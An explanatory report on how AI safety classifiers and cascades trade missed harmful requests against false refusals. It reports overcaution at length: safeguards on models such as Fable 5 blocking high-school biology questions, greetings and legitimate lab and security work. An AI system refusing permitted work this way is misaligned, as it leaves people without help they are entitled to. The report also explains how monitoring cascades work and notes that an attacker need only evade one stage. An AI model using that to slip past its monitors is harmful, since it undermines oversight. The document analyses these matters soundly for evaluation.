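1. While Claude writes its answer, a probe scores the exchange, meaning the request together with the answer so far. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run.
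2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer as normal. This happens for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. The system sends the remaining 5.5% to a larger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the larger classifier 45%. If the result is too high, it blocks the exchange.

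Out of every billion exchanges, the probe flags about 55 million for a closer look, and the system blocks 500,000 of those, or 1 in 110. If every flag led directly to a refusal, Claude would refuse all 55 million. Because a flag leads only to a closer look, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious.

In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a separate language model that used about a third as much compute per query as the second. It read all traffic, while the second stage read about 10%, so the first stage accounted for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe helped cut the whole system's compute by a factor of eight.

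When both stages must agree before the system refuses, their rates multiply:

combined false-refusal rate = first stage's false-positive rate × second stage's false-positive rate

combined recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall

In both formulas, the second stage's rate applies only to requests that the first stage passes on. The table shows the running example, with 99.5% recall at each stage and false-positive rates of 5.5% at the first stage and 1 in 110 at the second. The recall figures are assumptions, and the false-positive rates match Anthropic's traffic if nearly all flags are mistaken.

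| Per billion requests | Harmful | Legitimate | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the first stage | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reach the second stage | 9,950 | 54,999,450 | about 1 in 5,500 |
| Refused | 9,900 | 499,995 | about 1 in 52 |

The second stage has an easier job because the first has already removed most of the legitimate traffic. But each stage also misses some harmful requests. If both had a recall of 99%, the cascade's recall would be 98%, and the daily misses would rise from 100 to 199. For the same reason, an attacker has to evade only one stage.

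Multiplying the false positive rates of two stages, each measured separately on ordinary traffic, gives the combined rate only if the errors are independent, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag a legitimate request that the first stage flagged than any other legitimate request. Independence is unlikely for a question such as how nerve agents affected soldiers, which both stages may flag.

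Anthropic's earlier cascade suggests how much overlapping errors can raise the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set its second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. If the two stages' flags were independent, the cascade would flag 10% of 0.1%, or 0.01%. On production traffic, it refused 0.036%, more than three times as much. Some of the difference may come from comparing WildChat with Claude's own users, but overlapping errors probably explain a good part of it. If the first stage had also flagged every request that the second stage flagged, the combined rate would have been 0.1%.

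The production version deliberately links the stages by counting the probe's score again in the final decision. A legitimate request that gets a very bad score from the probe is therefore already closer to refusal when the larger classifier evaluates it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether the probe and a classifier make the same mistakes on legitimate requests, because the researchers measured agreement on attempts to get past the safeguards.

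### Google's probes and OpenAI's monitors

Google DeepMind has tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for the same probe design tuned in two ways, one of which puts more weight on avoiding false positives. The last row of the table applies the Bayes formula to these rates, treating all legitimate traffic as ordinary prompts.

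| | Main setting | Setting with fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Precision if 1 request in 100,000 is an attack | 0.13% | 0.40% |

The second setting triples precision but nearly doubles the misses, and about 249 flags in 250 would still be wrong. Raising the threshold is not enough when attacks are this rare. The false-positive rate is also almost ten times higher for harmless security questions, such as a request to check code for weaknesses, than for ordinary prompts, so one overall rate can't describe both a coding assistant and a recipe app.

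To choose the main setting, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. These weights apply to rates rather than to numbers of requests, so they favor ordinary users less than they appear to. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, one percentage point of false positives is about 10 million refusals per billion requests, while one percentage point of misses is 100 malicious requests answered. Even with the tenfold weight, one miss therefore counts as much as about 10,000 false refusals.

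The team also built a cascade, but of a different kind from Anthropic's. Its probe has two thresholds. The system accepts requests below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and asks a full language model only about those in between. Some requests therefore get no second opinion before the system flags them, and the false-positive rate is a sum:

false-positive rate = share of legitimate requests above the upper threshold + share in between × language model's false-positive rate on those

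The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has put probes into production for Gemini, but these results are for an experimental version, so the deployed system may perform differently.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-step check for biological threats in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT launched in July 2025 that carries out tasks on the web. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological threat the answer falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

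OpenAI's first stage checks whether a request is about biology, not whether it is dangerous, so it sends all biology requests to the reasoning model, including a student's question about cell division. Suppose that 2% of requests concern biology and that these include all the harmful ones in the running example. The reasoning model then receives 20 million requests per billion, of which 1 in 2,000 is harmful. To make half its refusals correct at 99% recall, it can wrongly refuse about 1 legitimate biology request in 2,000. This allows the same number of mistakes as 1 in 100,000 across all requests, about 9,900 per billion, although it sounds much easier to achieve. The filter saves money and rules out false refusals of recipes and tax questions, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the reasoning model.

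### Is it an error to refuse a legitimate person who asks a forbidden question?

A developer might object that this overstates the number of mistakes, because a classifier judges the content of a request and can't know the requester's intent. If the policy forbids instructions for growing a dangerous virus, refusing to give them to a vaccine researcher is the policy working as intended.

The objection correctly describes what a classifier can do, but it doesn't make a mistaken flag on permitted content correct. The calculations above already classify requests by the policy rather than the sender, and even on that generous definition, precision in the running example is 1.9%. The objection would succeed only if forbidden content were much more common than 1 request in 100,000. That is possible, and a review of flagged requests would show whether it is true.

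There are also reasons to consider who sent a request, not just its content. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent separate help with weaponization, which OpenAI considers unlikely to have any legitimate use, from "high-risk dual use" biology, which includes work on vaccines and medicines. The agent is trained to give no detailed practical help with either. But OpenAI was also planning a program to give vetted customers detailed answers to dual-use questions, while keeping weaponization off limits for everyone. Under such a policy, a vetted customer would get an answer to a question that the agent would refuse from other accounts. OpenAI has therefore accepted that the sender matters, at least where it can check who the sender is.

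The precision of security alerts can depend heavily on which alerts count as correct. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organization's networks, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Precision was therefore 0.01% if only true attacks count, 27% if failed attempts count too, and 76% if every correct match counts.

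The same thing happens with the 509,895 refusals in the running example. Suppose that a tenth of the refused harmful requests came from people who meant to do harm, and that 80% of the mistaken refusals involved dual-use questions, which the current policy permits but a wider one would forbid.

| A refusal counts as correct if | Correct refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| the sender meant to do harm | 990 | 0.2% |
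| the current policy forbids a full answer | 9,900 | 1.9% |
| a wider policy, covering all dual-use questions, forbids it | 409,896 | 80% |

Every user gets the same response in all three rows. A developer could truthfully report 80%, but it would have to apply the wider policy to the requests the system answered as well. If the system had also answered 600,000 dual-use questions that day, these would count as misses, and its recall would fall from 99% to about 41%.

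## Who receives the mistaken refusals?

The system in the worked example wrongly refuses 0.05% of legitimate requests, or 1 in 2,000. If these refusals were spread evenly across users, someone sending 22 messages a week, the ChatGPT average worked out earlier, would get one about every 21 months, which few people would mind. But the refusals are spread unevenly, because a classifier for detecting weapons and malware requests makes most of its mistakes on harmless requests that resemble them.

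### How an average hides concentration

Suppose that 0.1% of legitimate requests concern virology or exploit code (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and that half of all false refusals fall on them. In round numbers:

| Assumed day | Legitimate requests | False refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology or exploit code | 1 million | 250,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Everything else | 999 million | 250,000 | about 1 in 4,000 |
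| All requests | 1 billion | 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The same calculation works for any group:

group's false-refusal rate = overall rate × group's share of false refusals ÷ group's share of legitimate requests

Suppose an AI mistakenly refuses 0.05% of all requests, and half of those refusals fall on the 0.1% of requests that concern sensitive subjects such as virology. The rate of mistaken refusals on those subjects is then 0.0005 × 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 0.25, or one in four. A virologist who asks 20 such questions in an afternoon can expect about five mistaken refusals. Someone who sends 22 messages a week and never asks about these subjects can expect one about every three and a half years.

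The overall false-refusal rate also barely changes when mistaken refusals become much more common for a small group. If the developer blocked every request about virology and exploit code, the rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.125%, and the developer could still truthfully report that it answers more than 99.8% of legitimate requests.

Even a well-made classifier can concentrate its mistaken refusals in a few subjects, because harmful requests probably cluster in those same subjects. If all 10,000 harmful requests in the worked example concerned virology or exploit code, the system would make 9,900 correct refusals and 250,000 mistaken ones there, so its precision would be 3.8%. Its precision in every other subject would be zero. A refusal sent to a virologist would therefore be more likely to be correct than one sent to a cook, even though the virologist would receive far more mistaken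 refusals.

The 1 in 4 figure is an assumption chosen to show the effect. Measurements of Google's experimental probe showed the same effect in a much milder form. The probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. The best evidence from a public product comes from Claude Fable 5.

### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic calls the harmless questions it blocked false positives, so it is fair to count them as false refusals even though the company expected them.

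An unsigned online report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, describes a small test of how widely the blocking applied. Its author took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, for a total of 120. The author sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session and told it to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether Fable 5 answered or returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy.

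| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about which senses depend on chemicals. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so Fable 5's safeguards very likely caused the blocks, rather than a fault in the test.

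The overall rate of 36% (43 blocked questions) means little by itself because it depends on how many questions the author took from each subject, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. On the three ordinary science courses (high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine), 32 of 45 questions were blocked, or 71%.

The samples are also very small. The author emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test found no blocks in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8%. The test ran once, on one version of a classifier that Anthropic can change at any time. Still, a classifier that wrongly blocked only a few percent of biology questions would almost never block 15 out of 15.

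Established testing organizations found a similar pattern with larger tests. Vals AI, which ranks models on benchmarks, saw so many refusals that it had Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among the tests most affected. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch.

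These two scores show roughly how often Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures changed about 38% of all answers from right to wrong, so it must have refused at least that many. It can't have refused more than 44%, because that was its total failure rate. Yet Vals AI's overall index, which covers a range of economically useful tasks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone who read only the index could not have known that Fable 5 was refusing about two in five graduate science questions.

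Fallback rates also depend heavily on the type of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before release, found that the model fell back on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. It separately reported rates of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, and only 2% on general work tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long, multi-step tasks, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35%. Anthropic's own figure, under 5% of sessions, is an average across whatever its customers were doing.

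Cybersecurity results are harder to reconcile. The exam probe found no blocks on 15 computer security questions, while The Batch says that Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity. Part of the explanation may be in Anthropic's guide for developers. As Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, describe it, the cybersecurity classifier looks for exploits, malware and attack tools, whereas the biology one covers laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms. An exam question about encryption contains no attack code, but a hands-on security task may well do. In biology, a textbook question can easily mention a molecular mechanism. (Giraffes are another matter.)

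### How much a blocked user loses

The two GPQA scores imply that Opus 4.8, the weaker fallback model, correctly answered at least 84% of the exam questions Fable 5 refused. A student who accepted its answer would usually have got what she needed.

Anthropic's own apps normally switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the API, a flagged request came back as a refusal unless the customer's programmers had asked for a fallback, which they had to do on every call. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. The same biology question could therefore get an answer in one product and an error message in another.

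Long tasks give a classifier more opportunities to interrupt. When Anthropic's next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September 2026, the biology company LatchBio ran it on LatchBio's own benchmarks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, which covers 10,552 runs, reports that the model refused every long task. On one drug-development benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. Typically, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, so the user received only part of an analysis after waiting for it.

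LatchBio's results also show how much refusals vary within one profession:

- Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity or bacteria resist antibiotics.
- It often refused to interpret human genetic data, for example how a person's gene variants affect the response to a drug.
- It never refused tasks about the animals that laboratories commonly study, such as zebrafish and mice.
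- It seldom refused to help build the software for an analysis, or to count genetic differences without interpreting them.

A mouse geneticist and a clinical geneticist could form opposite opinions of the same product. Refusal rates also depended on the software running the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when an agent program called Pi ran it and 16.8% when Anthropic's Claude Code ran it.

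Some of these refusals were correct under Anthropic's policy on dual-use biology, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. The pathogen refusals probably count as correct refusals in the table, but some of the refusals to interpret patients' data look false. LatchBio doesn't separate the two, so its figures measure how much help biologists lose, not how often the classifier wrongly refuses under that policy.

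The loss was smaller for cybersecurity work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, needed help from a fallback model. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, or by about 16 tasks, so roughly 16 of the 23 succeeded with that help. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable to June's 8%, which was a share of tasks, because a blocked task can be much longer or shorter than the average one.

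### When the mistakes follow a person

In the week of Fable 5's launch, some professionals reported that it refused harmless requests. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, TechCrunch). Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, found that Fable would not answer any query, not even "hello". He told the Wall Street Journal that he suspected the cause was his chat history, which includes biological topics (story carried by Mint, *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*).

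Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had the same trouble in Claude Code. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his bug report, in which he wrote that the system switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account. In one session, he had typed only a greeting and the model had read no files.

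Journalists look for people with complaints, so these cases can't show how common the problem was. They suggest that a block may depend on something other than the message itself. Nobody has publicly established what triggered the classifiers in these two cases. Unutmaz's guess is plausible, since Anthropic's classifiers for its later Opus models also check stored memory, but Famulare's session seems to have contained very little that could trigger a classifier.

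A false-refusal rate of 0.05% could mean that every user has 1 request in 2,000 wrongly refused. If errors are tied to accounts, the same rate could mean that 1 user in 2,000 has every request wrongly refused and nobody else has any, assuming all users send the same number of requests. Those users can't avoid the refusals by rewording their requests.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company launched in February 2026. Automated monitors look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledges that they may occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no number of users. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining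 a program that verifies identity. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. That should help a web developer who gets flagged once more than it helps a penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission and so sends suspicious-looking requests all day.

### Language, dialect and stated identity

Other groups may also receive more than their share of mistaken refusals. A classifier trained on fewer examples in Swahili than in English may misjudge more Swahili requests, and one trained mostly on one dialect can mistake harmless slang in another for violent language. The Fable 5 exam probe can't test for this, because its author used the same English instruction throughout and told the model nothing about who was asking.

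To test directly who receives mistaken refusals, researchers could translate the same harmless questions into several languages, or add a sentence such as "I am a nurse" to half of them, and compare the refusal rates. With everyday questions, they would need about 47,000 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-refusal rates of 0.10% and 0.05%. If they instead chose prompts that a model often refuses, and the rates were 30% and 20%, they would need about 290 per group.

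Researchers have long used provocative prompts to study mistaken refusals. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, many of them worded like dangerous ones, and OR-Bench, from 2024, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts generated with language models. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have had years to train on such examples. Their scores didn't estimate what ordinary users experience, and comparisons between groups have the same limitation. If a model refuses 30% of tricky prompts in one language and 20% in another, the gap on everyday requests could be much smaller, or larger.

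### Why false refusals go uncounted

A developer hears about a mistaken refusal only if the user notices it and reports it:

complaints = false refusals × share noticed × share of those reported

If an AI made 500,000 false refusals a day, and users noticed half of them and reported 1 in 1,000 of those they noticed, the developer would receive 250 complaints a day. If the developer made its notices clearer, so that every user noticed, complaints would double even though the number of mistakes stayed the same. The people who complain are also unusual. Famulare's report was on a public site where programmers track bugs, which a high-school student blocked on a biology question would probably never visit.

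Fallbacks are particularly easy to overlook. OpenAI asked Codex users to report mistaken rerouting, but when it wrote its explanation, only the latest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. Other versions were due to follow within days. Similarly, if a classifier in Claude's API blocks a streamed request before any text appears, the user sees the weaker model's answer with no marker at the point of the switch. Later answers in the same conversation may also lack a marker. The final usage record shows which model responded, but a company that logs only the model it requested will record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

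Logs record what users sent, not what they needed. Someone who rewords a question three times before getting an answer adds three refusals for one need that was eventually met. Someone who gives up after the first attempt adds one refusal, although the need was never met. A biologist who reads Anthropic's advice and doesn't try Fable 5 adds none.

The overall rate of false refusals can even fall because users leave. Suppose half the requests about virology and exploit code in the worked example disappear because the people who sent them have moved to another assistant. False refusals in those subjects fall from 250,000 a day to 125,000. The overall rate falls by a quarter, from 0.05% to about 0.0375%, but the classifier is as likely as before to refuse a virologist who stays. To distinguish this from a real improvement, the developer would have to track the refusal rate within each subject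 and check whether the specialists are still using the assistant.

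## Can a test on thousands of prompts show that a system is safe for billions?

Many of a system's mistakes don't appear in complaints or logs, and a new model has no logs. Before release, a developer sorts prompts into harmful and harmless ones and tests the model on them. A few thousand prompts are enough to measure a miss rate of 1% fairly well. They can't show that the miss rate is as low as one in a million, even if the model handles every prompt correctly.

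### The rule of three

Suppose a system refuses every harmful prompt in a test. Its true miss rate, p, may still be above zero, because the test may have happened to contain none of the prompts it gets wrong. If the n prompts are independent, then

P(no failures in n prompts) = (1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

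highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit. The table applies it to the 10,000 harmful requests a day in the worked example, and to a million a day.

| Harmful prompts tested without a failure | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses a day at 10,000 harmful requests | Misses a day at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
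| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days | 1 |

The true number of misses could be much lower than these limits, or zero. In a test of n prompts, one miss raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n. A single miss in 3,000 prompts therefore raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The same rule applies to false refusals, where the volume of requests is far larger. If a system answers all of 3,000 harmless test prompts, it could still refuse 0.1% of legitimate requests, or 1 million in every billion. Even if it answered all of 3 million test prompts, it could still refuse 1,000 legitimate requests a day if it received a billion of them daily.

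The prompts also have to be independent, but in practice many are variations on one another. If a developer writes 300 harmful questions in ten versions each, and the system always treats the ten versions alike, the test has 300 independent prompts rather than 3,000, and the limit on the failure rate is 1%.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives its top grade to systems that produce violating responses to fewer than 0.1% of its hazardous prompts. That is ten times stricter than the 1% miss rate in the worked example. If the same rate held in live use, it would still allow up to 10 misses a day at 10,000 harmful requests a day, and up to 1,000 at a million. The score is also only an estimate. A system that gave 11 violating responses to 12,000 prompts would score 0.09% and earn the grade, but its true rate could be as high as 0.15%.

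### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper limit doesn't show how strongly a clean result favors a safer system over a more dangerous one. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by comparing a system that fails at a given rate with one that fails at half that rate. The example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts.

If the two failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 7% chance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. The rarer the failures, the less a clean result proves, because a test of that size would probably have found none at either rate.

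A test can be reassuring even if it finds a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so finding only one is evidence that the rate is lower.

Kaur also calculates that even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur compares eight existing test suites with this kind of limit and concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur doesn't claim that failure rates for weapons requests fall below the limit, since those rates are largely unmeasured. If they do, developers would need another kind of evidence, because no affordable set of prompts would be large enough.

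Another approach is red-teaming, in which testers search for failures by deliberately attacking the system. According to Kaur, an attack's value as a test depends on how much more often it works on an unsafe system than on a safe one. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on an unsafe system and a tenth of the time on a safe one. Ten independent failed attacks are then about 350 times as likely if the system is safe, which is far stronger evidence than the 520 clean prompts provided. But the evidence concerns only that attack, not ordinary harmful requests.

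### What recent system cards report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship model and, in an appendix added on September 22, two less capable models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The card's biology test measures errors in both directions. The table converts the published scores into error rates.

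| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: unsafe response | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Dual-use: unsafe response | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Harmless: unnecessary refusal | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Astra gives unsafe responses to severe prompts about 28 times less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refuses harmless biology prompts twice as often. In biology, OpenAI seems to have accepted more false refusals in return for fewer unsafe responses. Its overview says that Astra improves on earlier models on both measures, which may be true across all subjects. OpenAI calls the increase in false refusals for GPT-6 Sol and Luna "modest", but Sol's rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, to more than three times what it was.

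The results for cybersecurity are mixed. On prompts in the style of production chats, the safety score fell from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for Astra and 95.7% for GPT-6 Sol. In two sets of simulated tasks where the model acts as an agent, Astra's score rose from 98.5% to 99.7% in one and fell from 99.8% to 99.2% in the other.

The biology table doesn't give the number of prompts, which matters most when failures are rare. A score of 99.8% could mean 1 failure in 500 prompts or 10 in 5,000. The true failure rate could be as high as 0.9% in the smaller test, but only about 0.3% in the larger one.

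Anthropic describes both kinds of error in similar terms for its recent models. It reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, kept high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. Fable 5.1's safeguards, according to Anthropic, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks.

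In an older card, from 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of forbidden requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. This gain of 1.5 points cut the failure rate by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

### Why these rates can't be multiplied by traffic

Astra's error rates on the test can't reliably predict how many errors it will make in public use. Multiplying its 2.2% false refusal rate by a billion legitimate requests gives 22 million false refusals, which is clearly wrong because the test contains only biology prompts. If 2% of requests concerned biology, the total would be 440,000, and even that assumes that ordinary biology questions resemble the ones in the test. Multiplying its 0.2% miss rate by 10,000 harmful requests gives 20 misses a day, which is no more reliable. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards around the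 public product, which should catch some of the misses, and real harmful requests may be easier or harder to recognize than the test prompts.

OpenAI warns against this kind of multiplication. Its main set of safety tests, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modeled on difficult examples from real use that existing models were not yet handling ideally. OpenAI writes, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." On the August version of these benchmarks, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.9% for requests about violent wrongdoing and 99.7% for nonviolent wrongdoing. The first score does not mean that the model mishandles 4% of all requests about violence.

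Results in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) show how much the choice of prompts matters. The system card compares a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, with the older Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of prompts. One set comes from real conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI generated the other set from its safety policies, aiming at difficult cases. The company says neither set reflects how often the models fail in ordinary use.

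| Unsafe responses | Older model, real prompts | Older model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 10% | 43% | 10% | 16% |
| Self-harm | 11% | 28% | 4% | 2% |
| Emotional reliance | 12% | 28% | 18% | 9% |

On mental health, the older model fails either a tenth or more than two-fifths of the time, depending on the prompts. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 does much better than the older model on the synthetic prompts but worse on the real ones, though the difference on the real prompts isn't statistically significant.

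A test built from prompts that an old model handled badly also exaggerates how much its successor has improved. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, but mostly on different ones. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 99%, although they are equally safe. Such a test is still useful for checking whether known weaknesses persist.

To predict misses in live use, a developer has to weight each kind of request by how common it is there:

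live miss rate = sum over all kinds of (share of live harmful requests × miss rate for that kind)

Suppose 95% of live harmful requests are plainly worded and the system misses 0.1% of them, while the other 5% are disguised and it misses 10% of them. The live miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, which is about 60 misses a day if there are 10,000 harmful requests a day. Applying the miss rate from a test with equal numbers of each kind, about 5%, would give an estimate of 505 misses, while the rate from a test with only plain prompts would give 10. A test can therefore overstate the number of misses if it has too many hard prompts, or badly understate it if it omits a rare kind of request.

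Mistakes in grading add to the uncertainty. Developers usually have a language model judge the responses, because people can't read them all. Suppose that a system really gives 3 harmful answers to 3,000 prompts, and that the grader also marks 0.5% of the acceptable responses as harmful. It reports 18 failures instead of 3. A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. If it overlooks half of all harmful answers, a clean result on 3,000 prompts allows a miss rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%:

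highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of harmful answers the grader catches)

### Forecasting the worst request from a small test

A test usually records only whether each answer was acceptable, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to get more information from each prompt. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

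1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate each one's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it is harmful.
2. Rank the prompts and look at the highest probabilities, since much of the risk often comes from a few prompts. The top 1% shows roughly what the worst of 100 prompts is like, and the top 0.1% shows the same for 1,000.
3. Plot how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that the points should fall near a straight line on a suitable scale.
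4. Fit the line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

The suitable scale is −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. If this is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, then each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third:

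| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a million requests are likely to include at least one whose wording leads the model to give a harmful answer about one time in 15.

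The forecasts can also be turned into the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when each request gets a single answer:

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single request has a high probability, because many small risks add up.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all requesting instructions for making it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third were too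 low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which assumed that all the probabilities followed a standard bell-shaped curve on the same scale, was too low 72% of the time.

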